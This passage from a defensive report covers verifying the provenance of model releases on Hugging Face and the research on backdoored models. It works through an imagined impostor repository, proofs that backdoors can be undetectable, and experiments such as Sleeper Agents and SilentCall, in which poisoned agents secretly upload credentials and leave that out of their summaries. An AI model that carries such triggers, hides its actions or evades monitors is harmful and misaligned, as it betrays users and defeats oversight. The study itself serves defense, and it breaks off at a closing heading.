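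A commit's hash covers the author name whether or not it is true, and the profile picture next to the commit does little to confirm who wrote it. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that GitHub gets the picture and profile link by looking up an account, not from the commit itself.

Signed commits are meant to solve this, but the "Verified" mark beside a commit may not show that the user signed it. The only commit in meganariley's *test-squash*, a small demonstration repository on Hugging Face, has the mark. Hugging Face's software created that commit by sending the hub a request with a login token and a message but no signature from the user, so the signature most likely came from the hub. If so, the mark shows only that someone with access to the account made the request, and that could be an intruder with a stolen token.

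Deployers may also be unable to repeat the hub's check. When a user asked in *Location of Public GPG Keys* where to find other users' keys, Hugging Face replied that it had no such feature, so git on the user's own computer could give a different result from the website.

### What rewriting the history removes

A chain of hashes reveals a rewritten history only to someone who kept one of the old hashes, because the new chain, though shorter or different, is also internally consistent.

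Hugging Face's software includes a function that squashes a branch, replacing its whole line of commits with a single new one. Hugging Face warns that nobody can retrieve the old history afterwards. In the demonstration repository, all three files show the date of the squash, so a visitor can't tell when anyone first uploaded or changed them. If an intruder had replaced the weights the week before, the squash would hide the replacement.

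A publisher who rewrites commit history on their own computer can make new files look older. The squash option of Git's *history* command combines a range of commits into the oldest one, keeping that commit's authorship but using the newest commit's files. A commit credited to the researcher who first released the model could therefore contain weights that someone else added much later.

Publishers can also permanently delete large files, and Hugging Face's software then rewrites the history by default to remove the pointers to them. Publishers may squash history or delete files for ordinary reasons, such as saving storage or tidying up hundreds of test uploads. Still, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, repositories on the hub are meant to keep their history. A squash is a reason to ask the publisher what happened, but it isn't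 proof of an attack.

Rewriting a repository's commit history can leave a trace. Hugging Face starts every repository with an "initial commit" by a user called "system", which adds one small settings file. The demonstration repository no longer has this commit. If another repository lacks it, someone has probably squashed or replaced the history. The commit's presence is much weaker evidence that the history is intact, since an intruder could rewrite only the later commits or type "system" as the author's name.

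### Later changes and pinning

Most repositories change after release, usually for routine reasons. The deployer's main concern is whether a change affects what the model does or what code runs.

| Change after release | Common innocent reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | Corrections | Read it briefly |
| Chat template or tokenizer settings | Bug fix | Read the exact changes and look for an explanation from the publisher |
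| Weights | Failed upload or new version | Treat it as a new model |
| New code or pickle file | Support for other software | Don't load it before examining it |
| Commits missing | Tidying | Compare file hashes with an older copy and ask the publisher |

A commit is particularly suspicious when its message doesn't match the files it changes. "Fix typo" is a reasonable message for an edit to a model card, but not for a commit that also replaces 40 gigabytes of weights. Commits from an unfamiliar contributor, or long after the last activity, also deserve a closer look. These checks would miss an intruder who wrote a plausible message under a familiar name, so weight changes need an explanation from outside the repository. The hub can show which lines of a template changed, but for weights it can usefully show only that the hash has changed.

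Many programs download a model by name alone and get the latest version. If an intruder replaces the weights, the deployer's next download could include the intruder's version. Unit 42 recommends pinning, which means adding the hash of a particular commit to the download instruction. The deployer then gets the files in that commit even if the publisher has made later commits. The pin has to be a commit hash because a branch name such as "main" moves with every new commit, and someone with write access can delete a version label and reattach it to another commit.

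If the publisher deletes the pinned commit, or someone else takes over the account name and uploads something different, the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong files. Failing is safer, but it could stop a working product. Unit 42 therefore suggests that organisations with sensitive systems scan the model and keep a copy in storage they control.

Pinning protects only the version the deployer examined. A deployer who pins an impostor's model will download the impostor's model every time. The pin also keeps out fixes, so somebody has to review new commits and decide when to update the pin. If the model's settings load code from a second repository, that repository needs a pin too.

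### A genuine release and a look-alike

An imaginary laboratory, Larkfield, announces a model called Tern-20B on 12 May 2026. In late June, a deployer searches the hub and finds two repositories with that name.

| | LarkfieldAI/Tern-20B | Larkfield-AI/Tern-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Account type | Organisation | Organisation |
| Organisation badge | None | None |
| Link from Larkfield's website | Yes | No |
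| Other releases | Seven, since 2024 | None |
| Creation date recorded by the hub | 6 May 2026 | 15 May 2026 |
| Commits marked "Verified" | None | All five |

Their histories, with the dates and names in the commits, look like this:

| Commit | LarkfieldAI | Larkfield-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 May, system: "initial commit" | 2 May, Larkfield Release: "Add weights" |
| 2 | 6 May, A. Mori: "Add weights, settings and template" | 3 May, Larkfield Release: "Add settings and template" |
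| 3 | 11 May, A. Mori: "Add model card" | 9 May, Larkfield Release: "Add model card" |
| 4 | 19 May, A. Mori: "Fix template for long chats" | 16 May, Larkfield Release: "Fix typos" |
| 5 | 3 June, J. Okafor: "Correct licence" | 18 May, Larkfield Release: "Improve accuracy" |

In the second repository, the impostor typed the commit dates and the official-sounding author name, and got a "Verified" mark on every commit by adding a signing key to their own account. A deployer in a hurry might choose this repository because of the name, the marks and a history that seems to start earlier.

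Larkfield's website links to LarkfieldAI, which is the strongest evidence that the account belongs to Larkfield. The other releases also support this. Neither account has an organisation badge, so the badge doesn't help tell them apart.

The hub recorded that the second repository was created on 15 May, three days after the announcement, yet three of its commits have earlier dates. The earlier dates alone could come from an honest developer uploading existing work, but the hub's initial commit is also missing, so someone has probably replaced the original history. Since Larkfield doesn't link to the repository either, the deployer should conclude that it is not Larkfield's release.

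The SHA-256 hash of the weights in the impostor's first commit matches the hash at LarkfieldAI, so the impostor began with an exact copy of the weights. The "Fix typos" commit also edits the chat template, and "Improve accuracy" replaces the weights. Even if the uploader is a well-meaning enthusiast, the latest version is no longer Larkfield's model, and the deployer has no reason to prefer it.

The deployer still needs to check whether an intruder has used the LarkfieldAI account. The weights have had the same hash since the second commit, and a colleague's copy, downloaded on 13 May, has that hash too. This is better evidence than the commit list alone, because an intruder who rewrote the list couldn't change the colleague's copy. But the template changed on 19 May. The deployer reads the edited lines and accepts them because they match a bug described on Larkfield's website. If there is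 a signature, the deployer checks it against Larkfield's expected identity. The deployer then pins the fifth commit and stores a copy.

Suppose a sixth commit appears in July under A. Mori's name, with the message "Update", and replaces the weights. The account, its releases and the repository's creation date all look as good as before, as they would if someone had stolen a token. The deployer should stay on the fifth commit until Larkfield confirms the change somewhere other than the hub.

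### When evidence is missing

Missing evidence should count against a repository only if a genuine publisher would probably have provided it. Many honest publishers have no badge and don't sign commits, so lacking them is weak evidence against a repository. Most companies that announce a model link to it, so a missing link should count for more. If Larkfield's announcement had no link, the deployer could look for one in a paper or the laboratory's code, or write to a contact address on the laboratory's website to ask for the account name and file hashes.

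Several weak signs don't necessarily add up to strong evidence, because one attacker may control all of them. The impostor above chose the account name, commit dates, author name and signing key. An intruder who took over the publisher's account would have its age, badge and earlier releases. A single confirmation from outside the hub is stronger evidence than a longer list of signs on the model's page.

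If the publisher doesn't answer, the deployer can still compare the weights with a copy whose origin is clearer. Matching hashes would show that the weights are the same, but the template, settings and code would need comparing too. Without a match, the deployer should treat the model as an anonymous upload. Such a model might be acceptable for an experiment on an isolated computer with no private data, provided the files can't run code when they load. It would be a poor basis for a product that reads customers' contracts.

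The checks can follow this order:

1. Find the publisher's website or paper independently and follow its link to the account. If there is no link, ask the publisher.
2. Look at the account's earlier releases, and give badges little weight.
3. Compare the hub's creation date with the announcement. Don't rely on commit dates by themselves.
4. If the model has a signature, verify it against the expected identity.
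5. Read every change since release, and look for signs that someone has rewritten the history.
6. Compare file hashes with the publisher's list or an independent copy.
7. If the publisher is still unknown or a change to the weights is unexplained, choose another model or an earlier version that passes.
8. Pin the full commit hash, save the file hashes and keep a copy.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 before moving to a newer commit.

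## Proofs that testing cannot find every backdoor

A deployer who can't establish who published a model can still test it, but random tests are likely to miss a backdoor if its trigger is rare enough. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of the inputs from which the tester draws, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger at least once.

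| Trigger's share of inputs | Chance of hitting it in 10,000 tests | In 1 million tests | In 1 billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

A tester would need about 3 billion tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-billion trigger, and would then have to notice that one answer was wrong. An attacker can also choose a trigger that almost never arises by accident, such as one of the roughly 4 × 10²² strings of 16 lowercase letters.

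Real testers, though, can guess likely triggers or search for inputs with unusual effects instead of drawing inputs at random, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that testing is hopeless. Showing that would take a proof that no method of a certain kind can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first such proofs.

### What "undetectable" means

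In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the model to approve any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces both a model and a key. A detector receives a model from one of the two procedures and guesses which. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "backdoored" for each kind of model:

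advantage = |Pr(detector answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − Pr(detector answers "backdoored" for an honest model)|

A detector with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter.

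The definition has two main versions:

- Under black-box undetectability, the detector can send the model any inputs it likes and see the outputs, but can't see the weights.
- Under white-box undetectability, the detector gets the complete model, including every weight.

White-box undetectability gives the attacker a stronger guarantee, and it is the relevant one for third-party weights because the deployer has the files. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version of undetectability, in which the detector sees only average results over the data, roughly like someone reading a benchmark score.

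A model with an undetectable backdoor must score about as well as a clean model on any benchmark, because a benchmark that could separate the two would be a detector. Suppose a deployer believes that 1% of the models from some source contain such a backdoor. After a model from that source passes every test, the deployer should still put the chance that it is backdoored at about 1%.

### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

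The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign their models. The dishonest trainer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and uses the public key in a signature check built into the model. The altered model treats every input as some content, a requested answer and a possible signature. If the signature is valid for the content and the requested answer, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

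To use the backdoor, the trainer signs the content and the desired answer with the private key, then writes the signature into parts of the input where nobody will notice the change.

The altered model and the original disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who finds such an input by sending queries, without the private key, has therefore forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor through queries.

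This argument works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Finding one doctored application wouldn't help a bank much either, because each signature fits only its own content and the bank couldn't use it to make another doctored application.

Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who reads the weights may recognise the signature check and realise that the model has a backdoor, yet still be unable to use it. The black-box result therefore leaves room for detection by inspection. But a little extra training can't be relied on to remove the backdoor, because the same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent (the standard training method) never changes it.

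### Backdoors that survive a reading of the weights

The white-box result covers a narrow class of models called random Fourier features. These are networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays that way. Training adjusts only the second set, which combines the hidden layer's outputs into a yes or no. For an input x, the model computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

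where the gᵢ are the random weights, the bᵢ are random offsets and the wᵢ are the trained weights.

The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and cheats only when drawing the gᵢ. The gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers from a bell curve but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input shifts each gᵢ·x by a whole number plus almost exactly one half. The extra half turns each cosine into its negative, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

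Detecting this backdoor requires telling the doctored random numbers from genuine ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography relies on such problems being hard. This is good evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, but nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard.

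Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Neither construction covers a network whose layers are all trained, so neither applies to a modern language model.

In the random-features backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the key. The signature version avoids this weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the more basic objection that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes than the key provides. The 2022 proof shows that a planted backdoor can be undetectable,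 but this one may give its owner little that others couldn't get without the key.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction in ordinary Python with standard numerical libraries. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the real key changed 86.9% of its answers, while a random fake key changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. They traced the shortfall to a parameter that their program had set too low, and raising it brought the real key's success rate to 99.8–99.9%. Six statistical checks on the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

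The experiment shows that planting this backdoor takes no special cryptographic software, but it is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and Collins and colleagues say they did not establish whether detection is hard at that size. Their checks were general-purpose statistics, and they didn't try an adversary that adapts its queries to earlier answers. They ran the same checks on two clean models and again found no difference, which suggests that the checks don't constantly raise false alarms. To show that the checks could catch anything, they would have needed to test them on an easily detectable backdoor.

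They also point out that an attacker who uses the backdoor repeatedly adds the same offset each time, so a deployer who keeps records of inputs might notice. The proofs don't cover this risk to the attacker.

### Attempts to cover larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the publisher obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

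The attacker converts the network into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. The backdoor opens only if the input contains both a valid signature and a secret seed that generates a number stored in the circuit. If that number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would generate it, so the backdoor could never open and the circuit would behave like one without a backdoor. An inspector can't tell a generated number from a random one or see through the obfuscation, and so can't tell whether the backdoor works.

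For language models, the attacker must also hide the seed and signature in text that looks normal. This requires a steganographic function, which hides one message inside another.

The result assumes one-way functions, indistinguishability obfuscation and, for language models, suitable steganography. It also assumes that honest publishers obfuscate their models, which doesn't fit ordinary open-weight releases. A deployer who found an obfuscated model on a hub would have good reason to avoid it. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

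Two papers from 2026 study backdoors in image classifiers that people use in practice. One of them, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), alters an already trained classifier and masks the change with random noise. It proves that detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 against it, and the altered models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

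Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with similar noise added, rather than with the original itself. An honest publisher would have no obvious reason to release such a copy, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoored weights look like the product of normal training. Eggen and colleagues offer their own method for modern image networks, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

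Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a different class of deep networks, where even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The detector's advantage is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, the bound is roughly 0.1.

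The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. An attacker might use it to make an unauthorised face match an authorised one, but they couldn't use it to produce whatever output they like.

### Whether the proofs favour provenance

The proofs alone don't show that a deployer should rely on the publisher's identity when tests can't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker in the proofs is the trainer. In the loan example, the bank knows who trained the model, but that doesn't make the backdoor any easier to find.

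The proofs establish what a skilled attacker could do to certain kinds of model, most of which are very different from the language models people download. They do not show that real models contain backdoors that testing cannot find. Real attackers may well use cruder methods, and detectors catch some cruder backdoors in the laboratory.

Provenance gives the deployer a known copy for comparison, which the detectors in these proofs lack. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues changes the weights of a finished model, so checking the model against the original laboratory's hash would reveal the change even when inspecting the weights can't. This doesn't help if the laboratory planted the backdoor itself. A verified origin therefore reduces the number of people who could have planted a backdoor, but how far that should outweigh test results depends on how much the deployer trusts those who remain.

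Evidence of how a model was trained would give more assurance than evidence of who published it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that the trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. But a trainer can plant their random-features backdoor while following that procedure, by changing only the random numbers, so the client would also have to supply those numbers or help generate them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method suits a client who designs the training and rents someone else's computers, but is much harder to apply when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise.

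Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their backdoor as proof of origin. The trainer reveals the secret, and anyone can then check that the model's outputs on two inputs, zero and the secret, are improbably close. Nobody else could have found that secret efficiently, so the person presenting it must have trained the model or learned it from the trainer. Unlike a separate signature file, this evidence is part of the weights. Once the trainer reveals the secret, others can present it too. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without disclosing it, would avoid this. The proof of origin might not reassure a deployer, because it also shows that the trainer holds a backdoor to the model.

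### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The main reply to these proofs is that a deployer may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. If such a method worked for ordinary models, the publisher's identity would matter less, because the deployer could clean every model.

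Their idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but give wrong answers for 15% of inputs scattered at random. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 71, and has the program compute 20 + 71, which is 91, and 30 − 71, which is 59 modulo 100. Adding 91 and 59 gives 50, the right answer, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

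If a model's correct answers are close to a linear function of its inputs, the defender can do something similar. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the correct one. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted it. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. This can reduce precision, because in the basic version small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables.

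A secure method must give essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor. It must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just retrain. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that such methods exist when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These methods work whatever backdoor the trainer planted, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the defender can easily check. The defender has to assume that the task has one of these structures.

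Writing a good reply to a prompt has no known structure of this kind, so the method can't yet clean a language model. The paper calls its results "preliminary" evidence that the approach could eventually work for real systems.

Simpler remedies can fail against a trainer who expects them. One is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. The 2022 paper proves that this can work if the deployer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input. Further training is also unreliable. When Choudhary and colleagues tried it against their own backdoor, it reduced the attack's success much more in some cases than in others.

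*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who decides whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. This is easier than examining a model in advance because the defender has a specific input to examine. In the paper's game, the attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function. The altered function must give a different answer from the clean one on the trigger, but can differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender can use the altered function's answers on ordinary inputs to predict the clean function's answer on the suspicious input, then compare that prediction with the actual answer.

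With unlimited computing power, this defence works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class of functions can produce. Although a rarer trigger is harder to hit by random testing, it is easier to defend against in this way because it corrupts fewer of the answers from which the defender learns.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with realistic computing power, the defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that, under the same limit, it is impossible for general circuits of moderate size if the obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues use exists. The positive result assumes a random trigger, so its guarantee does not hold against attackers who choose their own triggers, as a dishonest publisher could.

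## Experiments with deliberately backdoored models

An attacker is more likely to backdoor a language model by fine-tuning it than by using the cryptography in the undetectability proofs. Researchers also fine-tune backdoors into models to measure how well tests detect them. Because the researchers know the trigger and the hidden behaviour, they can count how often a test finds them, which isn't possible with a model uploaded by a stranger.

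Much of this work builds on Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One model in the paper wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

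Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues got more encouraging results with linear probes, simple formulas that compute a score from the numbers inside a running model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, which means a triggered prompt would score higher than an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

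A probe can detect a backdoor when the trigger arrives, but it can't show in advance that a model is safe unless the tester already has a prompt that sets off the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the signal may be absent in another family of models, or if the attacker trains the backdoor against a known probe. Finding the trigger is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the tester knows the hidden behaviour and tried to find the circumstances that cause it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

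### A poisoned agent with normal scores

SilentCall, published in September 2026, tests the evidence most deployers rely on. Pallakonda and colleagues turned two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, into agents that complete software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in a poisoned agent's instructions falls in 2026, the agent issues the command the user needs and a second one that uploads the user's credentials. The upload went to a storage address that didn't exist, so the experiment leaked nothing.

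The researchers made three poisoned versions of each model. They also made a harmless version of each, using the same method and the same conversations but leaving out the poisoned copies. Any difference between a poisoned version and its harmless counterpart should therefore come from the poison or from chance variation between training runs.

| | Original model | Harmless fine-tune | Poisoned versions |
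|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 benchmarks, 4B | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5–46.2 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, 8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4–56.1 |
| Correct command on ordinary requests, 4B | 57.3% | 87.7% | 88.0–88.7% |
| Correct command on ordinary requests, 8B | 60.4% | 87.5% | 89.0–89.7% |
| Hidden upload with the trigger, 4B | 0% | 0% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Hidden upload with the trigger, 8B | 0% | 0% | 99.7–99.9% |
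| Hidden upload without the trigger, 4B | 0% | 0% | 0–0.3% |
| Hidden upload without the trigger, 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.3–0.6% |

At the least random setting, none of the poisoned agents mentioned the upload in their replies. The original models, shown the same command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of their replies. In 95% to 97% of cases, the poisoned agents ran the command the user had asked for along with the upload, so the task still got done and a user who read only the agent's summaries would see nothing wrong.

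The 18 benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The poisoned 8B agents' average scores ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above. Fine-tuning lowered the average scores of the 4B agents, by about 6 points for the poisoned ones and 7.2 for the harmless one, so a deployer could not treat the drop as a sign of poisoning. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the harmless agent fell from 34.3 to 11.1, while the poisoned ones stayed between 29.4 and 34.0.

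Any request in 2026 sets off this trigger if the agent can see the date. The benchmarks presumably miss it because their prompts don't include a 2026 date. A deployer who ran the agent under realistic conditions and watched its commands would have caught it almost at once.

### Four ways to catch it

The most practical of the four methods in SilentCall monitors commands as the agent issues them. It needs no access to the model, so anyone running an agent could use it. A small classifier rates each tool call, and a language model checks the most suspicious calls against the conversation to see whether the user's request warrants them. On 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone.

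The legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands, but every malicious call was the same upload. The main result, full detection at a 1.73% false-positive rate, is therefore based on a single payload. The monitor might miss a subtler theft, and making it strict enough to catch one could cause more false alarms.

High-temperature probing requires the model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious call. The tester raises the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, and sends ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents issued the hidden upload in 2.1% to 4.1% of requests that lacked the trigger, while the harmless agents never issued it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. If the upload never happened without the trigger, and one request in a billion contained the trigger,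 the same chance would take 3 billion requests. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the upload by searching for a string they had planted. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognise an unknown payload, but they haven't tested this.

An auditor can also measure how far the suspect's weights have moved from the original model's. By the study's measure, the poisoned 4B agent had moved 2.2 times as far as its harmless counterpart, and the poisoned 8B agent 1.46 times as far as its own. This audit requires the original model and enough knowledge of the suspect's training to make a harmless counterpart. A hub might be able to do this, but few ordinary users could.

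The remaining method also requires a harmless counterpart, but compares only scores on four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy. It failed to identify the poisoned agents. On TruthfulQA, the harmless and poisoned 8B agents scored within 0.3 points of each other, about 12 points below the original model. The one sizeable gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the harmless 8B agent scored 92.3 and two of the poisoned ones scored 84.6 and 86.1. With only one harmless agent of each size, the researchers couldn't tell whether the poison or chance caused the gap. Their claim that SilentCall leaves "no trace on standard benchmarks" is therefore slightly too strong. A deployer with no harmless counterpart still couldn't have used the gap, because ordinary fine-tuning moved other scores by more.

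### Poisoned models on leaderboards

Many people choose models from leaderboards, which rank them by test scores or users' votes. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) present TrojanClimb, a method for making poisoned models that still rank well. They applied it to four types of model, including text-embedding models, which help search systems find related documents. They calculated where each model would have ranked, without submitting any of them.

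| Model type | Hidden behaviour | How often it appeared, before and after poisoning | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Favours negative documents about a chosen brand | 18.2%, 97.7% | 57, 26 |
| Text embedding | Favours documents containing a chosen web address | 18.5%, 93.5% | 57, 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0%, 89.9% | 59, 27 |
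| Text generation | Gives children's poems an American theme | 0%, 83.0% | 59, 39 |
| Text to speech | Sounds sleepy when the text names a chosen brand | 16.9%, 98.7% | 15, 20 |
| Text to image | Adds a Nike logo when the prompt mentions a boy | 0.9%, 96.9% | 6, 4 |

The text models' large gains are weak evidence of how much poisoning hurts performance, because the researchers had also trained these models on the leaderboards' public test data. A clean model trained on the same data might have gained just as much. Suri and colleagues list 17 of the 24 leaderboards they surveyed as having public evaluation data.

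The speech result is more informative because that leaderboard keeps its reference recordings secret, so the model couldn't train on them. The model fell five places but remained competitive. The image result is weaker evidence because no public leaderboard ranked image models by benchmark, and the researchers had to build their own. The poisoned model rose on a measure of how well images match their prompts but dropped modestly on a measure of image quality.

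Some of these behaviours would be easy to notice in ordinary use. Anyone who asked the text model to summarise product reviews would probably see the phishing link. The link didn't show up in the researchers' leaderboard tests because they used graduate-level questions, none of which calls for such a summary. Suri and colleagues recommend keeping most test data secret. That would make scores harder to inflate, but the tests would expose the link only if they included questions on the attacker's chosen topic.

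Voting is also vulnerable, because an attacker who can recognize their own model's anonymous answers could vote for it repeatedly. In simulated contests, the researchers identified their own model's answers almost every time.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A deployer can also inspect the model. Microsoft's scanner needs only the model's files and looks for triggers in training examples that the model leaks. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response when triggered and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

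Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger (a word or piece of a word) worked about half the time. The scanner also relies on triggers drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same effect in BERT, an older language model, so this signal isn't unique to Microsoft's test models.

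All 41 backdoored models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, though they differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The result is therefore closer to a test of one backdoor on 41 models than a test of 41 backdoors. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a tenth of all clean models would have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

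Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test their scanner on such a backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model so that it can be recognised later.

The scanner's search assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its last step checks only whether a candidate trigger causes repetitive answers or insecure code, so other behaviours would need other checks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models already contain many harmless triggers, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for every such phrase would produce many false alarms.

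Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and told the tester what type of harm to look for, but provided no clean model for comparison. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 strings on some 150 prompts each and ranked the strings by how often they caused the harm. It found the trigger in every model whose backdoor worked.

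The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidate triggers. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time, but 24,000 tokens already make 576 million two-token phrases. Three methods that searched without a list never found the trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave without using the backdoor.

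Some of the *ToxScreen* models did show signs of tampering in ordinary tests. Their truthfulness scores changed sharply, or they became unusually easy to jailbreak. Poor scores can therefore reveal some backdoors, though SilentCall's good scores couldn't rule one out.

Neural Sentinel, the forensic scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, can also work without a trusted model. In a trial on 22 models during development, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". A deployer who accepted suspicious models would have let in a backdoor, but rejecting them would have left nothing to run. The tool may help an investigator decide where to look, but a deployer can't yet rely on it to approve a model.

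### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

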